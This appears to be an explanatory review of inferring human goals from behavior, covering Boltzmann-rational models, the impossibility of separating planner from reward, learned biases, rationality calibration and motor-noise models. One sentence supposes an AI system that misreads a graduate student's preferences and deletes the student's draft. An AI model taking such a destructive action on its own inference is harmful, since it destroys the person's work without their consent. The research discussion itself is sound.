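# Inferring what people want from behavior, using explicit models of human limitations

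## From behavior to goals: the problem and its basic model

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from a record of their behavior. Control engineers and scientists who study movement call it inverse optimal control, usually when the behavior is continuous motion. AI researchers took it up because it is hard and perhaps impossible to write down what an AI system should pursue in a complex task, and human behavior is evidence of what the system should pursue (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*).

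That evidence is ambiguous even in everyday cases. A woman walks past one café every morning and buys her coffee at a second one further on, which most people rate lower. She may prefer the second café, or she may never have noticed the first, whose door is round a corner. Her walk looks the same either way, but a friend who wanted to treat her to a coffee would need to know which was true.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

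Researchers usually describe such situations as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state, which here includes the corner the woman is at, the hour, and whether she has coffee. She takes an action, such as walking on or going in, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A reward is a number for how much she wants an outcome or action, and a cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A demonstration is a record of the states she was in and what she did in each.

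An action can affect later rewards as well as the immediate one, so we usually measure it by its value, written Q. This is the reward at this step plus the reward she can expect from all later steps, with distant rewards often counting for less. Walking past the first café earns nothing at that moment, but it has a high value if she likes the second one better.

The forward problem is to find the best policy for a known reward, and the inverse problem is to infer the reward from a known policy or, more often, from a limited set of demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat Stuart Russell's 1998 definition, in which the observer has measurements of a person's behavior in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the person's senses take in, and a model of the environment. The Markov version that became standard drops the sensory measurements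 and assumes that the person sees the state as it is, so it does not fit the woman who never noticed the first café.

An observer who only wanted to predict the woman's walk tomorrow could copy her policy. But as Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a copied policy is tied to the conditions in which the person acted, whereas a reward can in principle carry over to new ones. If roadworks close her usual street, a copy of her route no longer helps, but the observer can still use what she likes in a café to predict where she will go.

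The inverse problem has no unique answer, even for a person who never errs. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behavior. Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four states in which a high reward at any one of three of them would explain the same policy. Choosing among the possible rewards requires extra assumptions or extra data.

### Where the problem came from

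Control engineers posed the question first. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy, looked for the criteria that would lead to it, and found solutions in a few simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, completely analyzed a narrow class of problems in which the system is linear with constant coefficients and one control variable, the controller can measure every state variable, and the cost is quadratic (a weighted sum of squares). He set out to find all the costs for which a given control rule is optimal.

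The first attempts on human data followed almost immediately. In their report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) took published mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks, in which an operator watches an error on a display and moves a control to cancel it. For each model, they computed the cost that the operator would be minimizing if the operator were optimal. In the simplest case, if the weight on squared control movement is set to 1, the weight on squared error is K(K + 2a), where a is one divided by the operator's lag and K is a multiplied by the size of the correction per unit of error. The more strongly an operator corrects a given error, the more the operator is inferred to care about error relative to effort.

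Two things in that report anticipate much of the later work. First, the human models included a reaction delay that Kalman's theory could not accommodate, so Obermayer and Muckler left it out, assuming that it was inadvertent and not part of the operator's attempt to track well. In effect, they had to decide which part of the behavior reflected the goal and which reflected a limitation. Second, some of the weights came out negative, as though the operators wanted error. In one set of eight fitted models, the weight on one variable was negative in every model. Obermayer and Muckler suspected that their assumptions were wrong, because the true cost might not be quadratic or the operators might be responding to quantities that the fitted models omitted. When they added one such quantity to one of the models, they could obtain a sensible cost. This is a single case from a study they called exploratory,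 but it is an early example of a wrong human model producing an absurd goal.

Ng and Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They still assumed that the observed behavior was optimal. They characterized all the rewards that fit a given policy and, as a rule of thumb, preferred the one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. But real demonstrations are rarely optimal, and within a decade several groups had replaced perfect choice with noisy choice. Among them were Ramachandran and Amir (2007) and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), who had different motives but arrived at nearly the same formula.

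### The Boltzmann-rational model

To infer a reward from imperfect behavior, an observer needs a human model: an assumed rule by which a reward, together with the person's limitations, produces behavior. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational model. It gives the probability that a person with reward R takes action a in state s:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β · Q(s, a, R)) / Z

Z is the sum of the same exponential over every action available in that state, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and errors are otherwise random. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, call β the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they take the best action approaches one. An action worth one unit more than another is e^β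 times as likely, which is about 2.7 times for β = 1 and about 20 times for β = 3.

The name covers several variants. Ramachandran and Amir apply the formula to each action separately and compute Q as if the person will act perfectly from the next step on. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths, so a path's probability depends on its total reward. They show the difference with three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes start on the same road, and the third starts on another. In the path version, each route has a probability of one third. In the action version, the driver first chooses between the two roads, so the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. An observer who used the wrong version would misjudge how much drivers like the separate route.

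Ziebart and colleagues fitted the path version to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, treating the road network as a decision process with over 300,000 states. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driver's actual route in 53% of cases, compared with 50% for the action version. Both noisy models predicted routes better than the assumption that drivers take the fastest one, which reached the same level of match in 43% of cases. The test could not show whether the model had correctly inferred how drivers weighed turns and road types, because nobody knew the drivers' true preferences.

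### From the model to an inference about reward

The human model runs forward, from reward to behavior. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

D stands for the demonstrations. The prior, P(R), is the observer's belief about the reward before seeing them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that puts most rewards near zero when only a few states are likely to matter. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of the observed actions if R were the true reward. If the person's policy stays fixed over time, the likelihood is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities at each step. The posterior, P(R | D), is the observer's updated belief. It spreads probability over many rewards, which suits a problem with many possible answers. Researchers often report only the posterior's average, or skip the prior and report the reward with the highest likelihood.

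With two options, A and B, the Boltzmann formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose a person picks A 73% of the time. The odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, which equals β times the reward difference, is therefore about 1. The choices determine only this product, so an observer who assumes β = 1 infers a reward difference of about 1, while one who assumes β = 2 infers about 0.5.

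Both observers agree that the person prefers A, which is enough for some purposes but not when the preference has to be weighed against something else. If A requires an extra walk that is known to subtract 0.7 from its value on the same scale, the first observer concludes that A is worth the walk and the second that it is not.

β also sets how much weight each observation carries. Say the observer knows that the person likes one option better by exactly one unit and has no idea which. After one choice of A, the probability that A is the favorite is 73% if β = 1 and 88% if β = 2. After three choices of A it is 95% in the first case and 99.8% in the second. An observer who puts β too high becomes sure too soon. Even so, Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier work often left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or fixed it at some convenient value. The practice persists: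 the main results of Villin and colleagues rest on an expert who is optimal up to random noise of a known level, and an appendix covers the case where the assumed level is wrong.

### Errors that are not random

The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that a person knows the options, works out their consequences correctly, and then slips at random. Random slips go in all directions, so they average out with enough data, but many human errors do not. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day and regrets it. More days of observation will not cancel this error, because it is the same each time. Hong and colleagues describe a person who steers a robot arm with an unfamiliar interface and misjudges how the arm will respond, so the robot infers the wrong goal. Errors in movement also don't fit the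 model, because muscle noise grows with the size of the command and so differs between actions.

The café example shows how much a systematic error can distort the inference. Suppose that β = 1 and that the woman likes one of the two cafés better by one unit, with each equally likely beforehand to be the one she prefers. After ten mornings at the second café, the basic model gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 that she prefers it. Now suppose there is also a probability of one half, whatever her tastes, that she does not know the first café exists and so always goes to the second. The same ten mornings then give a probability of about 51% that she prefers the second café.

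This is because a woman who knew both places and preferred the second by one unit would still have gone into the first about one morning in four. Ten visits out of ten therefore suggest that she didn't know both places, in which case her visits carry no information about her taste. The probability that she prefers the first depends on the assumptions. It rises to two thirds if her preference, whichever way it runs, is so strong that she hardly ever chooses against it, but that is still far from certain.

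An explicit model of limitations generalizes this step by giving the limitation its own variables (what the person believes, how steeply they discount the future, how many steps ahead they plan), which the observer infers along with the reward. Evans and colleagues do this for beliefs, discounting and random noise together. In the café case, this helps the observer judge their uncertainty more accurately and identify the missing fact. If a colleague told the woman about the first café last week and she still walks past it, the one morning after that is much stronger evidence of what she wants than the ten before. The observer cannot in general separate goals from limitations using behavior alone, so they also need facts of this kind.

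The observer needs data to estimate the extra variables and can get them wrong. For example, an observer who wrongly assumes that a person lacks information will attribute a choice to ignorance when it reflects a real preference. So it is an open question whether richer models of people improve the inferred goals, and under what conditions.

Every human model is wrong to some degree, so it also matters how a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues proved that for any assumed model, when actions are continuous, a very small difference between the model and the person's true behavior can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They also proved that if the behavior satisfies a certain smoothness condition, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error.

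## Finding the information that behavior leaves out

After seeing the woman at the second café on ten mornings, an observer still could not tell whether she preferred it or did not know about the other one. That calculation allowed for only one limitation, her not knowing. An observer who allows for any possible limitation learns nothing about her taste, however many mornings they watch. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this claim in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The methods that follow supply the missing information in different ways.

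### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy into two parts. The reward R is what the person wants. The planner p is a complete human model. It takes any reward and returns a policy, so it contains everything about how the person acts on what they want, including biases, false beliefs and gaps in attention. A planner and a reward are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, to separate the problem from a lack of data.

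The café choice is small enough to list every combination of reward function and planner. If the woman gets a reward of 1 from her favorite café and 0 from the other, there are two possible reward functions. A planner picks a café for each reward function, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | What she does if she prefers the first café | What she does if she prefers the second café |
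|---|---|---|
| Rational | Goes to the first | Goes to the second |
| Anti-rational | Goes to the second | Goes to the first |
| Ignores reward, always first | Goes to the first | Goes to the first |
| Ignores reward, always second | Goes to the second | Goes to the second |

She goes to the second café, and four of the eight combinations produce that choice. In two of them she prefers the second café, and either she is rational or she would go there regardless. In the other two she prefers the first, and either she picks whichever she likes less or she would go to the second regardless. If the observer starts with all eight combinations equally likely, seeing her choice leaves the probability that she prefers the second café at one half.

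The anti-rational planner is an example of a general trick. Any planner and reward (p, R) that fit the behavior can be replaced by (−p, −R), where the reward has the opposite sign and the planner reverses the sign back before it plans. The new pair produces exactly the same behavior from the opposite goal. The trick also works in the Boltzmann-rational model, where choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference. A person with β = 1 who likes A better by one unit acts just like a person with β = −1 who likes B better by one unit. Researchers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be zero or more, but no record of choices could confirm that assumption about people.

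The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns that policy for every reward meets the condition. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a no-free-lunch result, the usual name for proofs that learning is impossible without assumptions. This is worse than the older problem, in which several rewards make the same policy optimal. An observer could remove most of that older ambiguity by watching an optimal person in enough different environments, and what remains (the scale and zero point of the reward) does not affect which policy is best. New environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because the reversed pair produces the same behavior as the original in all of them.

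Acting on a wrong guess can turn out badly. Regret is the difference in value, under the true reward, between the best policy and the one followed. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that whatever policy an assistant follows, it will have at least half of the worst possible regret under some reward that the assistant cannot rule out. For example, if a friend who wants to bring the woman a coffee always buys from the second café, they may get it wrong every time, and if they toss a coin, they will still get it wrong half the time.

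### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Some of these explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the problem is not solved by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists routinely do when several fit equally well. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

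Their argument starts from a lower limit. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because anyone who has the pair can obtain the policy by running the planner on the reward, and that takes only a few extra instructions. They then construct three absurd pairs that are hardly more complex than the policy:

- A planner that ignores the reward and returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere. The person wants nothing.
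- A planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person wants everything they do, including their mistakes.
- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do.

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is also about as complex as the original pair, since it adds only two minus signs. Favoring simpler explanations therefore does not distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

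The result depends on how we measure complexity. Program length varies with the programming language, and a contrived language could represent the correct pair by a single symbol and every other pair by a very long string. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they use (such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward) add at most a small constant to the length. They leave the size of that constant to judgment. The size matters because a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of ten bits would make one pair about a thousand times as likely as another. But there is no reason to expect the difference to favor the correct pair, since a program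 that computes the lowest value is as short as one that computes the highest.

Changing the measure of complexity does not obviously help either. One could count running time as well as length, but the planner that ignores reward runs as fast as the policy. One could limit the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but each of the three absurd pairs has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude those three, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect other absurd pairs to pass, for example by using one trick in half of the states and another in the rest. The reversed pair also passes whenever the original does.

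They also conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. For example, a sensible planner would have to include anchoring, in which people's offers for goods shift with the last digits of their social security number, and specify how much stronger the effect is for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, both across cultures and with their own earlier opinions, so any particular verdict contains information that is not in the policy. If the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior would no longer favor the absurd pairs, but it would still fail to exclude them, because the problem of the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture.

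### Where the extra information can come from

People judge what others want all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would make it possible to infer what people want from their behavior.

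Another possible source is the person's reasoning. In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if Bob has both of the remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether she calls when her chances look good or when they look bad. But the inspector would need to know which parts of the reasoning represent the cards and which represent Bob, and nobody knows how to identify those parts reliably in a human brain.

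Researchers either assume a particular limitation, measure it on tasks where they know the reward, or try to learn it under weaker assumptions. Assuming one takes the least work, but *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes how it can go wrong. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that people underestimate how long work takes would infer that the student wanted to finish on time. An observer who assumes that people overvalue the short term may instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and an AI system that drew this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

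### Learning the limitation from data

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption does not rule out the reversed pair, so each of their two methods adds another. In the known-rewards method, the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. In the near-optimal method, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes the person plans almost optimally.

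Both methods use a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a standard planning procedure. That procedure repeatedly updates the value of each square on a map from the values of its neighbors. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. To make its policies match the observed ones, the researchers can adjust the network's weights while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the weights fixed.

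In the known-rewards method, Shah and colleagues trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then froze it and inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the near-optimal method, they first trained it on 7,000 simulated policies from a perfect planner. They then adjusted the weights and the rewards together to fit 8,000 of the demonstrator's policies, without being given the rewards, and only the initial training kept the learned planner close to optimal.

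The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 mazes. Seven squares in each maze carried a reward or a penalty, and any move could send the agent sideways instead. One agent was optimal and one was myopic. Two discounted hyperbolically, so they grew more impatient as a reward came near, and only one of them foresaw its own changes of mind. An overconfident agent overestimated the probability of the most likely outcome of each move, and an underconfident one underestimated it. Adding Boltzmann noise to each of the six produced six more, for a total of twelve agents. To score an inferred reward, Shah and colleagues computed the optimal policy for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that policy collected. The table gives the average score over all twelve agents and the individual scores for four of them.

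| How the observer models the demonstrator | All twelve | Optimal | Optimal with noise | Impatient without foresight, with noise | Overconfident with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% | 52.8% | 7.0% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Known-rewards method | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 79.2% |
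| Near-optimal method | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% | 47.7% | 8.7% |

Learning helped on average, mostly because it avoided the very low scores that came from assuming no noise, but it did not help in every case. The known-rewards method scored 21 points higher than the Boltzmann assumption on the noisy impatient agent and 5 points lower on the noisy overconfident one.

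Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate network as the planner was much larger than the benefit of learning. The last row of the table supports this for an optimal demonstrator, where an exact planner recovered a reward worth 98.1% of the maximum, about ten points more than either learned planner. The exact planner also did better on the other five agents without noise. Its score often fell sharply on the noisy agents, which brought its average well below those of the learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for noise would have been a stronger comparison, but the published results don't include one. The conclusion holds for demonstrators who don't make random errors, but is uncertain for those who do.

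Shah and colleagues also ran the near-optimal method without starting from the perfect planner. The average score fell to 2.6%, barely better than useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would suggest. But this version best predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves in mazes with the same rewards and new walls. Its accuracy was 72.4%, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from the perfect planner and 25.7% for the exact planner, even though the exact planner's inferred reward was nearly perfect. Accuracy is an imperfect measure here, since several moves are often equally good. Still, an observer who chose among these models by predictive accuracy would have picked the one with the worst inferred reward.

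### Measuring reliability on known goals

A less ambitious approach is to keep the Boltzmann-rational model and measure only its rationality coefficient, β. Ghosal and colleagues do this by giving people a known reward, such as a number of points for each color of tile in a grid, and asking them to pursue it. Only β is then unknown, and it is estimated as the value that makes the person's choices most likely. If someone picks a path worth one extra point 88% of the time, their β is about 2, and the observer can use that value instead of the default of 1 when the person's goal is unknown.

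The method needs little data if people are Boltzmann-rational. In simulations with four known rewards and five answers for each, Ghosal and colleagues estimated β with an average error of 0.05 to 0.06. They tested the method on demonstrations, comparisons (saying which of two paths is better) and decisions about when to stop a robot.

When calibration is impossible, they advise guessing a low β. Suppose a person slips and picks an option worth one unit less than the best one. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is at most e^−β, which is 37% for β = 1 and less than 1% for β = 5. An observer who assumes β = 5 would nearly rule out the true reward after one slip. Guessing too low is safer because, if the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is still among those that fit best, and the observer just takes longer to become confident.

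Fitting β can also partly compensate for a systematic bias. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a demonstrator who was both short-sighted and overly influenced by the most intense moments of an experience. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with the correct model of both biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. Fitting β removed most of the regret without the observer identifying the biases.

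This did not work for optimism, in which the simulated person overestimated the probability of good outcomes. The best-fitting β varied from one reward to the next, so a value measured on known goals did not apply to unknown ones. With extreme short-sightedness, the Boltzmann model fitted the behavior closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the observer could not tell which reward was the true one.

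β also affects which questions are worth asking. A demonstration seems more informative than a comparison, since the person chooses among all possible paths and not just two. Ghosal and colleagues found that this is true only of people who choose reliably. In a toy problem they constructed, comparisons were more informative when β was below about 1. Most of the options in that problem revealed little about the reward, and a person who chooses almost at random will usually land on one of them. With a comparison, the observer can offer the two options that would reveal the most. The drawback is that the observer may ask about something the person doesn't care about, and the risk grows with the number of things that the person might care about. In the toy problem, if there was only one such thing, the comparison was better at every β.

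People may also be more reliable at one kind of task than another, so an observer who can choose between kinds of question needs a β for each. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls and also compared pairs of paths. Fitting β improved the rewards inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped a great deal when the system chose which kind of question to ask. The sample was small, and the procedure assumes that people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own. Ghosal and colleagues say it is an open question how to estimate β without assigning goals.

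A single β also implies that a person is equally reliable in every state. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces it with a function β(s) whose value can differ from state to state. This can represent someone who chooses well on familiar streets and badly on new ones, but the observer then has to calibrate a separate β for every state.

### People who repeat their errors

Even with a β for each state, the Boltzmann-rational model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, and the observer knows that the person wants a short walk. The person takes route A four days in a row. The model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence, because it assumes that past choices carry no information about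 future ones once the reward is known.

Laidlaw and Dragan suppose instead that the person chooses a whole policy and then follows it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π))

J(π) is the expected total reward from following policy π. Better policies are more likely, but a person who has settled on a poor one keeps to it. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it after each action. For instance, suppose a person has a habit of taking either route A nine days in ten or route B nine days in ten, and the formula gives the worse habit, A, a probability of 27%. The observer's probability that the person will take route A is then 32% on the first day and, if the person takes A on the first four days, 90% on the fifth.

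Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to turn sets of random numbers into policies that earn a high reward and differ from one another. The training requires the reward and a model of the environment but no human data. The observer then watches a person and works out which policies fit the person's behavior.

They tested the method on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann-rational model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate human players, although it was given less than three minutes of play from the person it was predicting. It also produced better partners for a simulated human than the Boltzmann-rational model did. Surprisingly,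 partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as partners that could not.

The reward was known in all of these tests, and Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference to future work. They argue that a model that cannot explain behavior when the reward is known will not recover an unknown reward, and that a model that predicts behavior better should also infer rewards better. The first claim is more convincing than the second, because the model that best predicted behavior in Shah and colleagues' mazes produced the worst estimate of the reward.

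The café example shows how the policy distribution would change an inference. Under the basic model, ten mornings at the second café gave odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the woman preferred it. Suppose instead that she chose once between always going to the first café and always going to the second, and was 2.7 times as likely to settle on the better habit. Then the odds are 2.7 to 1 after the first morning and still 2.7 to 1 after the tenth. If people choose habits, repeating the same observation adds very little, so to learn more, the observer has to see how the person behaves when something changes.

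### People who are still learning

People may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a film recommendation system whose user is still trying out genres. The user finds out how rewarding each choice was, but the system sees only the choices. The paper examines what the system could learn under two different assumptions about the user.

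One assumption is that the user has no regret in the long run, meaning that their average shortfall compared with always taking the best option shrinks toward zero. The system can then identify the best option by copying the user's latest choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its total shortfall is at most one more than the user's. But it cannot learn how much the user likes the other options. To prove this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues imagine a user who always picks the same option. This user has no regret whether that option is the only good one or all the options are equally good. Whatever the system guesses, its total error in at least one of these cases grows in proportion to the number of choices the user makes.

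The other assumption is that the user's reward estimates converge on the truth and that the user always chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with a β that the system knows. The system can then count how often the user picks each option, take logarithms and divide by β. If the user picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, and β = 1, then thrillers are worth 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. The user's early, uninformed choices distort these figures, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks as choices accumulate, provided that the user has tried every option and doesn't pick any too rarely. They conjecture a similar guarantee for how closely the system can match the user's choice probabilities.

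The user who keeps making small mistakes is therefore easier to understand than the one who stops, because how often a user picks a worse option shows how much worse it is. This depends on the mistakes following a known formula. The work is purely theoretical, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann assumption does not capture real people's bounded rationality.

### What remains ambiguous when the limitation is known

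An observer who has solved the problem of the unknown planner knows exactly how the person is biased, but may still be unable to work out what the person should do, even with unlimited data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows this for people who do not discount the future exponentially. Exponential discounting applies the same factor at each step, and any other pattern can make a person's preferences change merely because time has passed.

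In one example, a person can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. Once inside, the person can exercise for −16 and receive +30 in benefits a step later, or go home for 0. This person gives the present step a weight of 1, the next step 1/2 and the one after that 1/3. Before the purchase, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than staying at home. Once the person is in the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Someone who sticks to the original plan buys the membership and exercises. Someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind buys it and goes home. Someone who foresees the change of mind doesn't buy the membership. The same rewards lead to three different behaviors, so the observer must know which type of person this is.

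Knowing a person's type is not enough to determine their rewards from their behavior. If the rewards for both options inside the gym were 40 lower and the reward for buying the membership were 20 higher, all three types would behave exactly as before, and so would their Boltzmann-rational versions. The choice inside the gym stays the same because both options lose the same amount. Before buying, the person gives the next step half weight, so the loss of 40 counts as 20 and cancels the gain.

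An adviser who wants to correct for the person's impatience would give every step the same weight. Under the original reward, buying and exercising is then worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the adviser should recommend it. Under the altered reward, it is worth 19 − 56 + 30 = −7, so the adviser should recommend staying away. No amount of data on the person's choices at the gym would show which advice is right.

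Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is almost universal in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. For any true reward, there is another reward that produces the same behavior but has a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the person and the adviser give the next step the same weight relative to the present. The theorem requires only that the person's actions can make some state more or less likely, which is true of nearly every environment. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting the person in the same environment, but it becomes a problem when the observer tries to remove the bias, which is usually the reason for modeling it.

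### Choosing a source of information

If the observer can assign goals, calibration is the best-tested option. It suits a robot or an assistant that will see the same person do many similar tasks, because the person's errors on the assigned goals predict their errors on the others fairly well. Measuring β alone takes about twenty answers. Shah and colleagues needed thousands of policies to learn a whole planner, so that approach makes sense only when data are plentiful and the errors are too systematic for a single β to capture. Neither method suits goals that nobody can assign, such as what someone wants from a career.

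An observer who can ask questions but not assign goals should prefer comparisons when the person finds the task hard, and demonstrations when the person is good at it. An observer who has only old records must make some assumption about the person. Assuming that people are close to optimal is most reasonable for tasks they do well, and a low β limits the error in the inference if they do a task badly.

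When a person always does the same thing, more records of it are of little use. The observer needs the situation to change, for example through roadworks on the usual street, or through removing the favorite option to see what the person picks next. If the person may lack a fact, telling them is better still, as when a colleague mentions the first café to the woman. An observer who wants to correct for someone's impatience needs direct evidence about the later outcomes, such as what people already in the gym say about how much they like being there.

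## Choosing a model of noise and effort in movement

An observer who has found a source of extra information still has to choose a model of the person's limitations. Movement is a good place to start, because researchers can record the path of a hand precisely and know a good deal about the errors that muscles produce. Suppose the woman at the second café reaches for a full cup. Her hand speeds up, slows down and closes on the handle slightly differently each morning. Some features of the reach reflect what she wants, such as not spilling, and others reflect what her arm can do. Researchers have changed their views more than once since the 1980s about which features reflect her wants and which reflect her arm's limits.

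### Smoothness as a goal

A hand could reach a cup along infinitely many paths, but in reaches across a table it moves in an almost straight line, and its speed follows a bell-shaped curve. In 1985 Flash and Hogan proposed that people choose the smoothest movement. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and their model minimizes the squared jerk added up over the whole movement. For a reach of distance D, *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* gives the solution as

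distance covered = D · (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵)

where τ is the fraction of the movement time that has passed. The hand covers only about 10% of the distance in the first quarter of the time. It reaches its top speed, 1.875 times the average, exactly halfway. A reach of 30 centimeters in 0.6 seconds would peak at about 94 centimeters per second. The model also reproduces the path of a hand that has to pass through a point on the way, as Katayama (2025) notes in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*.

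This model takes the duration of the movement as an input, so it cannot explain why people take longer to reach a small target than a large one. It contains no noise, so it doesn't explain why the path varies from day to day. It also treats smoothness as something people want for its own sake. An observer who used it would count smoothness among the woman's goals, and a robot built to serve her might waste time on smoothness she does not care about.

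### Noise that grows with the command

Harris and Wolpert offered a different explanation for smooth movement in 1998. The firing rate of a motor neuron, a nerve cell that drives a muscle, varies more as its average rises, with a standard deviation of 10% to 25% of that average. Larger commands to the muscles are therefore noisier, an effect called signal-dependent noise. Harris and Wolpert proposed that people choose the movement whose final position varies least for a given duration. Smoothness is a by-product of this choice, because abrupt changes require large, noisy commands.

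A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose a movement needs a total push U, spread over n equal steps, and the noise in each step has a standard deviation of k times the command. Each command is U/n, so its noise has a variance of k²U²/n². If the noise in different steps is independent, the variances add up:

variance of the total = n · k²U²/n² = k²U²/n

Dividing the same total push equally among twice as many steps halves the variance. With U = 10 and k = 0.1, a single push has a standard deviation of 1, and four equal pushes have a standard deviation of 0.5. Equal pushes give the lowest variance for four steps. Pushes of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same total but about twice the variance. If the noise did not depend on the command, each extra step would only add noise, and the fastest movement would be the most accurate.

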